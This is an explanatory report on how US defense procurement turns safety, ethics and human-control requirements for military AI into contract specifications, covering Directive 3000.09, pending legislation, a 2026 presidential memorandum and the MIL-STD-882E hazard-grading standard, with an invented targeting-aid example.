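# How Defense Contractors Handle Ethics and Safety Requirements, and What This Suggests for AI Laboratories

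## Who writes, builds and accepts a military requirement

Military procurement is the process by which armed forces buy weapons, vehicles, software and services. Governments also use it to make sure that what they buy meets their legal duties and policy commitments. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that this can conflict with supplying the armed forces, because the necessary checks slow delivery.

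A requirement is a statement of what equipment must do or must never do. Requirements that a system be safe, lawful and under human control pass through the same offices and companies as requirements about range or weight, and at each stage someone can keep, narrow or drop them. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, made agreements with four AI laboratories to build on their general-purpose models. Older contractors have decades of experience with such requirements, which offers some guide to how the laboratories will handle theirs.

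### From policy to contract

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical purchase into six phases: assessing the need, specifying it technically, inviting suppliers, choosing one, managing the contract, and reviewing the result. A single requirement spans a longer period, beginning in policy before anyone plans a purchase and ending when the product is in use. The steps come roughly in order in hardware programs, but they overlap and repeat in software and AI programs because the supplier keeps changing the product.

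Political leaders and senior officials write the policy. In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which say it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Suppose an army wants a drone that searches roads for vehicles, and the finished drone must meet this principle. The officials who wrote the principle get credit from ministers, legislators and allies when they publish it, and nobody judges them on how the drone turns out. Treaty law also applies at this level. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to determine, while they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use.

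The armed service that wants the drone then writes a need statement, which describes the military problem and what would solve it. Until late 2025, a council of senior officers from all the US services checked important need statements under a procedure called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. On November 7, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg began to dismantle that procedure with a memo, the U.S. Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Each service now settles its own requirements, except where the law requires a joint check. Feinberg also told the services to give buyers more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost. Few people defended the old procedure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported on December 3, 2026 that new weapons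 take 12 years on average to reach the troops. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, weaknesses in the traditional policies contributed to billions of dollars being spent on capabilities that did not consistently meet users' needs. But the change leaves fewer outsiders able to notice when a safety or ethics requirement is missing.

A program office, the government team that buys a system and manages its contract, then negotiates terms with a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract and is responsible for its subcontractors. These terms set what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who bears which risk. The U.S. Department of War is installing portfolio acquisition executives, each in charge of a group of related programs, above the program offices. Its November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives these executives direct authority over the people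 who do the contracting, testing and systems engineering.

Critics have long complained about the behavior the system rewards in its officials. *Bridging the Gap Between Authority and Execution* (2025), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, blames inherited processes and incentives for a culture driven by compliance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Durable Defense* (2026) describes incentives that favor continuity over experiment. Officials in such a culture protect themselves best by completing the paperwork. The department now wants to pay bonuses to program managers who take risks that turn out well, and it plans scorecards that track measures including delivery, production volume and the use of commercial products. This poses a problem for safety because a gain in schedule appears within a manager's term, while a rare hazard may appear years later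 under somebody else. The department concedes that it has often broken its own rules on how long managers should stay, and it intends to lengthen their terms.

Contractors face similar pressure. A draft memo obtained by Breaking Defense (2025) called for penalizing contractors in proportion to their delays. *From DAS to WAS* (2025), published on the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, concluded that the final reforms made speed the dominant measure for oversight, contracting and incentives. Under such terms, a late safety test costs the company money on a known date, while omitting the test may cost it nothing for years.

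The type of contract also affects how a safety or ethics requirement gets into it. Most defense purchases follow procurement statutes and the Federal Acquisition Regulation. An other transaction agreement is a binding contract outside most of those rules, and officials can include, amend or leave out terms, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains. The exemptions cover rules on solicitation, publication, competition and pricing, but procurement ethics and national security rules still apply, according to the service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Congress allows these agreements for research, for prototypes up to $500 million and for follow-on production up to $100 million. The department's leaders can exceed both limits if they declare the work essential to national security and inform Congress. Losing bidders have fewer and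 less certain ways to protest. The department counted 496 other transaction actions in fiscal year 2017 and 4,391 in fiscal year 2022, and in March 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth made the agreements one of the default choices for buying software. Supporters like their speed and their appeal to companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, while critics suspect officials of using them with traditional contractors partly to escape oversight. Regulation puts many clauses into a standard contract automatically, but in an other transaction agreement somebody usually has to ask for a safety or ethics clause and get the other side to agree.

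### From specification to use

The specification is the list of statements, usually containing the word "shall", that the contractor must meet and prove it has met. The program office drafts the top-level requirements before it invites bids, and the contractor breaks them down into finer requirements for each component. Goussac and Boulanin describe the task at this stage as producing requirements that are explicit, testable and contractable. For the imaginary drone, "governable" might become: "The aircraft shall abandon its search and return within five seconds of a stop command." This gives engineers a specific function to build and testers a time limit to check. If the requirement is left out at this stage, adding the function later means redesign, which costs money.

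The Pentagon is also becoming less strict about specifications. Its strategy calls for buying products that meet needs faster, "even when they do not meet every requirement." Companies are to look at an operational problem and propose what they already have or could quickly build. This lets firms compete that a rigid list of requirements would have excluded. It also means the program office may decide which shortfalls to tolerate after the product already exists.

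Engineers at the contractor and its subcontractors do most of the design. They decide what the operator sees on the screen, what the system records, and how hard it is to override. These choices determine whether anyone can use the system responsibly, but senior officials see few of them. The engineers report to managers who are responsible for schedule and profit. In software-heavy systems, an integrator combines other firms' products into the system the military uses, and it makes many of the same choices for components it did not create.

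Verification is the inspection, analysis, demonstration or test that shows whether the product meets the specification. Contractors do much of it, and government testers check their results and try the system under realistic conditions. The Pentagon has cut back its central test office and returned oversight of most programs to the services. It also wants the technical experts who certify systems to be accountable to program leaders and to help reduce the amount of testing. The department says that in some cases too many certifying officials with too little expertise caused delays and cost overruns, and that experienced engineers working closely with a program can judge which tests matter. However, testers' judgments are reliable only if they can reject a system without being penalized for it.

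Acceptance is the program office's decision that the contractor has delivered what it promised. The Army makes a further decision, called materiel release, before equipment goes to troops. In July 2026 it gave that decision to the portfolio acquisition executives (Edwards, 2026, *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy*). The Army says its safety, suitability and supportability standards remain in place. Taken together with the department's strategy, though, the policy lets one executive answer for the schedule, supervise the testers and decide when the equipment is ready. A good argument for this arrangement is that it makes one named person accountable. GAO, which judged the services' reforms against the practice of leading companies, faulted the services for hesitating to give portfolio managers full power over trade-offs. But GAO was asking how to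 deliver useful weapons on time, and a manager with that power can trade away safeguards as easily as performance.

Use is the last step. Commanders and operators earn promotion for completing missions, and they have to work with whatever the earlier steps produced. To stop the drone, someone has to know that the stop command exists, have a working radio link, and recognize when to send it. Software updates reopen the earlier steps, because a changed model is in some respects a new product that nobody has verified.

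Other countries shorten this sequence. Britain's 2024 procurement model limits equipment programs to five years and digital programs to three, and program teams field a minimum version first and improve it later. Ukrainian military units can buy directly from an online catalog of more than 1,000 products, so stating a need and making the purchase become almost a single step.

### Safety requirements and ethics requirements

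A safety requirement is meant to keep a system from harming anyone by accident. For example, a fuze must not arm close to its launcher. An ethics requirement prohibits certain uses of the system or bars it from making certain decisions. An example is a ban on using a camera network to track a country's own citizens, which someone can break even when the network works perfectly.

Engineers find safety requirements easier to specify than ethics requirements. Buyer, builder and soldier all agree that a fuze should not arm early. Early arming is a property of the fuze itself, so testers can fire a few hundred rounds and count the failures. Conventional hardware also gives the same output for the same input, and testers know from decades of practice how much confidence a given number of trials supports. Ethics requirements tend to depend on facts outside the equipment, such as who the target was,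 what the operator knew and what the commander intended. Testers cannot settle those questions on a range, and the supplier has often finished its work by the time they arise.

Vague wording makes this worse. Goussac and Boulanin compared nine sets of national and international principles for military AI and found that nearly all of them call for steps against harmful bias without specifying which kinds of bias count. A contractor cannot test for harmful bias until somebody defines it, for example as misidentifying one group more often than another by more than a set margin. Choosing the groups and the margin is an ethical decision that the policy left open, and if the program office does not make it, an engineer will. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols for their suppliers.

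The boundary between the two kinds of requirement is not fixed. The drone's stop command started as an ethical principle and became an ordinary function with a time limit, and record-keeping and access controls can change in the same way. But whatever cannot be reduced to a function gets lost. The stop command may work in every trial even though no one has decided when an operator should send it. Human judgment over the use of force, the subject of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is the hardest case. Machine learning also makes safety requirements harder to verify, because mathematical methods of proving that a system is reliable are difficult to apply to learned models. Testers therefore rely on simulations and field trials that give only a partial picture, and when a model fails, its engineers may not be able to tell why.

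### Three kinds of supplier

Long-established prime contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, build large systems to government specifications over many years. The F-35 fighter went from concept in the mid-1990s to first deliveries in 2011. By the Pentagon's count, it had 51 prime contractors after the Cold War and now relies on five to develop its most critical weapons. These companies know the safety standards and employ people to apply them. They are also hard to replace, which weakens any government threat to take the work elsewhere.

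A newer group of defense firms grew with venture capital funding. The best known are Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous systems. These firms tend to develop a product before looking for a military buyer. Representatives of both told a British parliamentary inquiry that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) found that the two firms had increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors. In 2025, Palantir won an Army contract worth up to $10 billion. The paper also describes industry leaders taking a growing part in policy on how the government acquires, tests and oversees the technologies they sell.

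AI laboratories train general-purpose models for a mass market, without a military specification. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to prototype AI agents for a range of missions. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) observes that the military mostly rents access to such technology and so has limited means of inspecting or controlling it. A laboratory's models may also reach the military through an integrator. Palantir, for example, owns the Maven Smart System, a command platform that US forces use in targeting, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI run inside it. In that position, a laboratory is closer to a parts supplier than to a prime contractor. Unlike most parts suppliers, however, it brings its own ethics requirements, as usage policies that bind the customer. The Pentagon's objection to such limits became a public dispute with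 Anthropic in early 2026.

### What the evidence can support

Most cases outsiders can study became public because something failed, for example when a crash led to an inquiry or an engineer went to court. When a program office kept an inconvenient requirement and nothing went wrong, there was usually no investigation or published file. The known cases therefore show how a requirement can fail but provide little evidence of how often it does.

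Secrecy further limits the public record. Toh and Ayoub note that the Pentagon's inventories of its AI systems are secret, and that defense bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. Companies treat much of the remaining information as proprietary, so even the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor what it has bought.

The literature is also mostly American or British. Goussac and Boulanin studied Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom as illustrations rather than as a representative sample. Ukraine reportedly conducts a legal and ethical review of products in its catalog, but few details are public. Even for the United States and the United Kingdom, Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how officials apply their AI principles when they buy quickly.

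Nearly all the well-documented cases predate the American reforms of 2025 and 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* reports that Congress has asked for a comparison of the old and new requirements processes, including who decides what at each point and how well each process works. Until the results of that comparison are available, predictions about how the reforms will affect safety rest mainly on reasoning about incentives.

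## How "human control" becomes a specification

Most governments accept that people should remain in charge of weapons that can find their own targets, but few have defined this precisely enough for an engineer to design to. Two phrases dominate the debate. Campaigners against autonomous weapons ask for "meaningful human control", meaning that people have enough information, time and power to govern each use of force. The US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." Neither phrase can go into a specification as it stands, because no test would show whether a product complied.

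### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapon reviews, brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it asked the British government to guarantee such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out control that is only a formality. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

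Roff and Moyes then listed what control requires. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the surroundings, and a chance to act in time. Someone must also be accountable for the result. Each item gives a specification writer something to design or check, but the list has no thresholds, so "accurate information" could mean live video or a week-old map.

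Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini tried to supply firmer rules in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020). They gave the human three roles: to stop the weapon when it malfunctions, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They then proposed if-then rules linking a weapon's mission and surroundings to a minimum level of control. At the strictest level, a person deliberates over every target. At the next two levels, a person approves targets the machine proposes or has a limited time to veto them. At the lowest, the machine attacks on its own. Strict control is the default, and looser control needs an internationally agreed exception, for example for systems that shoot down incoming missiles. A program office could use such rules to look up a mission and find out whether the software must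 wait for approval. But states would first have to agree on the rules, which they have not done.

*Coupling Levels of Abstraction in Understanding Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) locates human control in both military planning and design. In planning, commanders choose targets, areas and weapons well before launch. In design, engineers should make the system responsive to its users' reasons and its behavior traceable to a person who understands it and accepts responsibility. On this view, a weapon that picks its own target can still be under meaningful human control. The distinction is useful in procurement because a contractor can answer for the design but has no say in a commander's planning. It also creates a risk that the contractor and the commander each assume the other has ensured human control.

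### Why US policy refers to judgment

US officials chose wording that leaves more room for interpretation. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. "Judgment" covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who fires a homing missile into a stretch of sea where only enemy warships are sailing has exercised judgment, although nobody steers the missile. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

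The two phrases are closer in meaning than their supporters tend to suggest, since both can cover decisions people make before launch. The main difference is that "meaningful" sets a minimum, however unclear, while the "appropriate" level could sometimes be very low.

### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The department put its standard into Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued the directive in January 2023. The revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart and a working group, but it set no major new limits and prohibits no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, considered the original approach sound.

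A program office must establish whether the directive covers its product. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, munitions that are unguided or that an operator guides by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system. Because of the last exclusion, the directive may not cover software that recommends targets to a person, depending on whether officials treat the software as part of the weapon it serves. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software linking detection to attack should count as a weapon system in its own right. House members drafting the fiscal 2027 defense bill would instead require guidelines for AI that supports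 or recommends the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to attack, also count as autonomous. Makers of a semi-autonomous weapon intend it to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track and rank targets, choose when to fire, and home in by itself. The first definition depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what people intend it to do, so the same hardware could arguably fit both.

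Under the directive, a "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. But in practice the boundary is unclear. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and whether the commander's original choice still covers each attack.

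The directive requires every covered weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise an appropriate level of judgment about using force. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with their intentions or, if it cannot, stop or request further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also invokes Military Standard 882E, a safety standard that grades software partly by how much control it has. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision. The feedback it requires is about the system's status, and although data sources must be transparent to relevant personnel, it does not specify what evidence about a target an operator must see.

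The directive leaves those details to others. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for everything except the AI, and works with the chief digital and AI officer on requirements that implement the AI principles.

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. Both reviews include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the fielding decision. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer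 covers it.

Before development, the reviewers check that the design supports human judgment, limits the time and area of attack, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and minimizes failures. They also check the test plans, the plans for following the AI principles, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they want a completed legal review, a system for monitoring changes in use, and evidence that the controls, training, and doctrine work. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

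Formal development begins at a fixed milestone in major programs and after a preliminary design review in others. A newer supplier building a prototype under an other transaction agreement could therefore fly it in experiments for months before the reviewers had to approve anything. They must still approve it before units receive it for operational use, whatever kind of agreement it was built under.

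**Exemptions.** Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, by attacking objects such as incoming missiles during sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects
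- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, as some jammers do

Exempt weapons must still meet the design standard. Program staff are supposed to document why an exemption applies, and the working group advises services and agencies when asked. The organization that wants the weapon therefore appears to make the initial decision about whether it is exempt.

In cases of "urgent military need," any of the four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the approvals and the review procedure. A waiver does not remove the duty to design for human judgment or to obtain a legal review, but no senior panel would check the design.

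A defense official told reporters in June 2026 that the directive has always kept a human operator "in the loop," according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such rule and instead sets conditions for approving weapons that attack without further human input. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit these weapons.

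### What is known about the reviews

The department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. No public count of reviews, approvals, refusals or waivers has surfaced.

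Congress has given itself more access. The Congressional Research Service lists three laws that require the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of waivers. The committees may therefore know how often officials have used the procedure.

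The lack of public cases may mean that the review discourages programs from proposing risky weapons, or that companies and program offices are keeping products in the semi-autonomous category, where no senior review applies. Anduril's Altius drones can recognize and track targets and coordinate in swarms, according to Just Security. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop," who supervises and can intervene, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether to attack each target. If so, a weapon that might be able to act alone is being run as a semi-autonomous one. That limit can be genuine, but it may depend on settings and procedures that someone can change later. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside its exemption without senior approval, but outsiders cannot check whether they comply.

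### An illustration: six requirements for a targeting aid

The following example and its numbers are invented. An army wants software that searches drone video and intelligence records for enemy vehicles and proposes targets to an operator. The operator approves or rejects each one, and the software sends the approved targets to a weapon. The program office has to turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" into requirements that a contractor can meet and prove it has met, and it might begin with five.

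| Requirement | Verification | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The aid shall display the source and date of every record supporting a proposed target. | Inspection of the screens, then a test using records of known dates | Whether the record is true, and whether the operator reads it |
| The aid shall accept an approval only after displaying the target for 20 seconds. | Timed test | How many targets are waiting, and whether 20 seconds is enough |
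| The aid shall send a target to a weapon only after the operator has approved that target individually. | Analysis of the software for other routes, then a test | Whether the operator thought about it or just clicked |
| The aid shall send a cancel command within one second of the operator pressing "abort." | Timed test under heavy load | Whether the weapon receives the command and can still obey it |
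| The aid shall record what the operator saw and decided, with times, and keep the record for five years. | Demonstration in which testers reconstruct an attack from the record | Why the operator decided that way, and who must review the record |

A contractor could satisfy all five and deliver a product that nobody can use with much judgment. With the 20-second delay, an operator facing a constant queue could still approve 180 targets an hour while barely looking at them. The program office could add a limit of, say, 15 targets an hour, which is easy to write and test. But the limit would slow the army down, and a senior commander should decide whether that is acceptable. If nobody asks the commander, the product will probably have no limit.

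The requirement to show dates has a similar weakness. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A date could help prevent such an error if it shows the operator when someone last checked the building. If it shows only when someone copied the file, it would make matters worse, because an old record would look current. The specification has to define "date," and the engineer who builds the database may be the only person to notice the ambiguity.

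The abort requirement covers only the contractor's own product. Other companies may supply the radio link and the weapon, and each part could pass its own tests while the complete chain takes too long. Someone, usually the integrator or the prime contractor, needs a separate requirement covering the whole path from the button to the weapon. For a missile that cannot accept commands after launch, an accurate requirement would state that the operator can abort only before firing.

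All five statements describe the software. A sixth could specify how well people must perform with it: "Trained operators using the aid shall reject at least 95 percent of false targets." Testers would verify this by inserting known false targets into realistic sessions. If operators rejected all of them, 59 false targets would be enough to support the claim with 95 percent confidence, because an operator whose true success rate was only 95 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of rejecting all 59. If operators made one mistake, the testers would need 93. The calculation assumes independent trials, which is doubtful when one tired operator sees many similar images. Because an operator who rejected everything would pass this test, the office would also need to limit how many real targets operators may reject.

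This sixth requirement comes closest to the policy's purpose. Contractors also have the most reason to resist it, because the result depends partly on operators whom the army chooses and trains. The program office could accept some of that risk by supplying the operators and setting their training before the trial. The requirement still doesn't cover the pressures of combat or false targets unlike the ones the testers thought of.

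### Two legal wordings

Legislators face the same choice between listing functions and stating a purpose. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill. The draft retains the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also put the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses.

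European Union Regulation 2021/697 created the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint defense research and development. The regulation denies funding for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selection and engagement decisions in strikes against humans. Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures can still receive funding. Applicants prepare an ethics self-assessment, which the European Commission screens before signing a funding agreement.

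A program office would find the Senate list much easier to use. Supervision, intervention and records each correspond to a function, and several resemble the requirements in the targeting example. But the list sets no minimum time and includes no measure of whether supervision works, so a supplier could provide every listed function for an operator too busy to use any of them. The European wording addresses that problem in principle, since control that nobody can exercise is hardly meaningful. But it leaves applicants and screeners to decide what qualifies, and it requires only that control be possible, so a consortium might comply by including a supervised mode that the eventual buyer never turns on.

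The two texts also differ in scope. The Senate provisions would govern what the US military develops and uses. The European rule is a condition for receiving money from one fund, so a member state can still develop an ineligible weapon at its own expense. The rule also doesn't cover strikes against objects, even though such strikes can kill people nearby.

The Senate text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that tried to define levels of human judgment. Level 1 applies to weapons that pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail, and Level 2 to weapons that pose moderate to high risk. The definitions classify weapons by risk but do not specify what a person must know or do at either level.

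The Coons-Reed bill would also change the review itself. Review would start before prototyping, which would close the gap for prototypes, and each verification would expire after three years. But one under secretary would do the verifying, consulting the vice chairman before fielding, whereas the directive requires three officials to approve. The bill would also exempt certain defensive weapons from its human judgment requirement as well as from review, which goes further than the directive does. The committee did not copy the bill word for word, so these details may differ in the defense bill.

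### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary until September 3 to issue it, with a review every year after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command. The published memorandum does not mention "human judgment," so it neither protects nor removes the existing standard. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, but this definition does not require a person to do the monitoring.

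The memorandum also limits companies' control over AI systems that US forces depend on. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable such a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

Horowitz saw "a lot more continuity here than change" and pointed out that the department had already announced an update, as Breaking Defense reported. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, thought the deadline was tight. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried. In a letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth, he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might provoke accidents with hastily fielded systems so that host countries would restrict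 US access to bases (Gallego, 2026). About a week later, he had received no reply.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no new directive had appeared publicly. The department may have issued one without releasing it, in which case the law requires it to tell the defense committees. Meanwhile, it has continued planning for the weapons themselves. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a new command for uncrewed systems should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Companies preparing products for the command have only the 2023 directive as a public guide.

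It is also unclear whether the Senate text will become law. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, according to the Small Wars Journal, which expected the provision on human oversight to effectively override the president's order if enacted. That may be too strong, because although a law requiring "appropriate" judgment would stop the department from abandoning the standard, officials would still decide what was appropriate for each weapon. The last action listed in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a motion on July 27 to begin considering the bill. Lobbying continued into the autumn, with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sending its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the armed services committees of both houses on October 6. No enacted version had appeared by early December.

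### Whether vagueness is useful

A ship's crew may have less than 20 seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The delay that protects people in the targeting example could get that crew killed. US officials defend the word "appropriate" because of this kind of variation, and they are right that no single number would suit every weapon. Technology also changes quickly. Horowitz told NOTUS that his team had drafted the 2023 directive to be adaptable, and Republican Senator Mike Rounds expected any AI policy to be outdated within six months. A detailed rule could also encourage companies to build only what it lists.

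But this argument supports different requirements for different weapons. It does not explain why any weapon should reach its testers without a stated requirement. Under the directive, senior reviewers verify that a design allows appropriate levels of judgment, but they do not have to record what level is appropriate for that weapon, or why. Without that record, a contractor cannot know what it has to prove, and a later official cannot easily tell whether a software update has reduced the operator's role. The program office, which is under pressure to deliver, ends up deciding what the standard means.

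Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules show that a standard can vary by mission and still be definite. The department could do something similar without a treaty by keeping its general policy and having the reviewers approve a short statement for each weapon. The statement would cover what the operator must see, how long they have, what they can stop, and how often trained operators must catch an error. For the ship's defenses, the statement might allow no time for individual approval and put the human decision earlier, when the captain switches the system on and limits the area it covers.

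One reasonable objection to publishing these statements is that an enemy who knew how long operators must wait could exploit the delay. The department could classify the numbers and still write them into the contract, and it could include them in the reports on approved weapons that it must already send to Congress.

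## How a safety standard counts the human operator

MIL-STD-882E, the safety standard that Directive 3000.09 invokes, is more specific than the directive about what a human operator contributes. Under it, engineers give each safety-related software function a number that depends partly on whether a person can prevent an accident. The number determines how thoroughly the contractor must analyze and test the software, so including a human operator in the design can reduce that work.

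The current edition, 882E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), as amended in September 2023. The amendment came out of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), it defined civilian harm and added civilian protection to the examples of requirements that belong in a system's specifications. Hales listed no change to the tables for grading risk. A safety supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in May 2026.

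A successor to the standard has been under discussion for years. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force would prepare an 882F only if the group recommended a revision and a senior standards council approved it. No published 882F has surfaced.

The standard binds a contractor only when the contract requires it. If the contract requires it without further detail, only the definitions and the basic process apply. The program office must request anything more, such as a particular hazard analysis, by task number.

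### Grading a hazard

A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an event that unintentionally causes death, injury or damage. The program grades each hazard by how bad the mishap could be and how likely it is.

A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in the hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause at least one lost workday or cost at least $100,000, and anything less severe is negligible. Catastrophic is the highest grade, so a mishap that could kill one person gets the same grade as one that could kill a hundred.

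The program then reads the risk level from a matrix. The percentages below come from an appendix that offers them only as an example.

| Probability of a mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
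| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated," is for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training or warning can move a hazard to that level.

The appendix allows these percentages to be applied to each firing or to a launcher's whole life, and the choice can change the risk level. Suppose a weapon hits the wrong target once in 2,000 firings. The probability per firing is 0.05 percent, which is remote, so the risk is Serious. But if each launcher fires 1,000 times in its life, the chance of at least one wrong strike per launcher is about 39 percent, which is frequent, so the risk is High.

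An official with the right authority must accept a known risk before the program exposes anyone to it. The standard originally relied on Pentagon instruction 5000.02 to specify which official. At the time, that instruction assigned High risks to the military service's acquisition executive, Serious risks to the program executive officer, who oversaw a group of programs, and the rest to the program manager. The 2023 amendment refers to the whole 5000 series instead, and the Pentagon has since reorganized these offices, so the titles may now differ. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the system's users, at a level equivalent to the accepting official's, must also formally agree.

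### Where human approval ranks

The standard ranks ways of controlling a hazard from most to least effective:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
2. Change the design so that a mishap is less severe or less likely.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the chain of events.
4. Add devices that warn people.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

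For a drone that might attack a civilian truck, the first option could mean leaving the drone unarmed, and the second a smaller warhead. An engineered feature might prevent the drone from firing outside a set area. A warning might alert the operator that a record is old. The lowest-ranked option would be an instruction in the manual to check the video before approving an attack.

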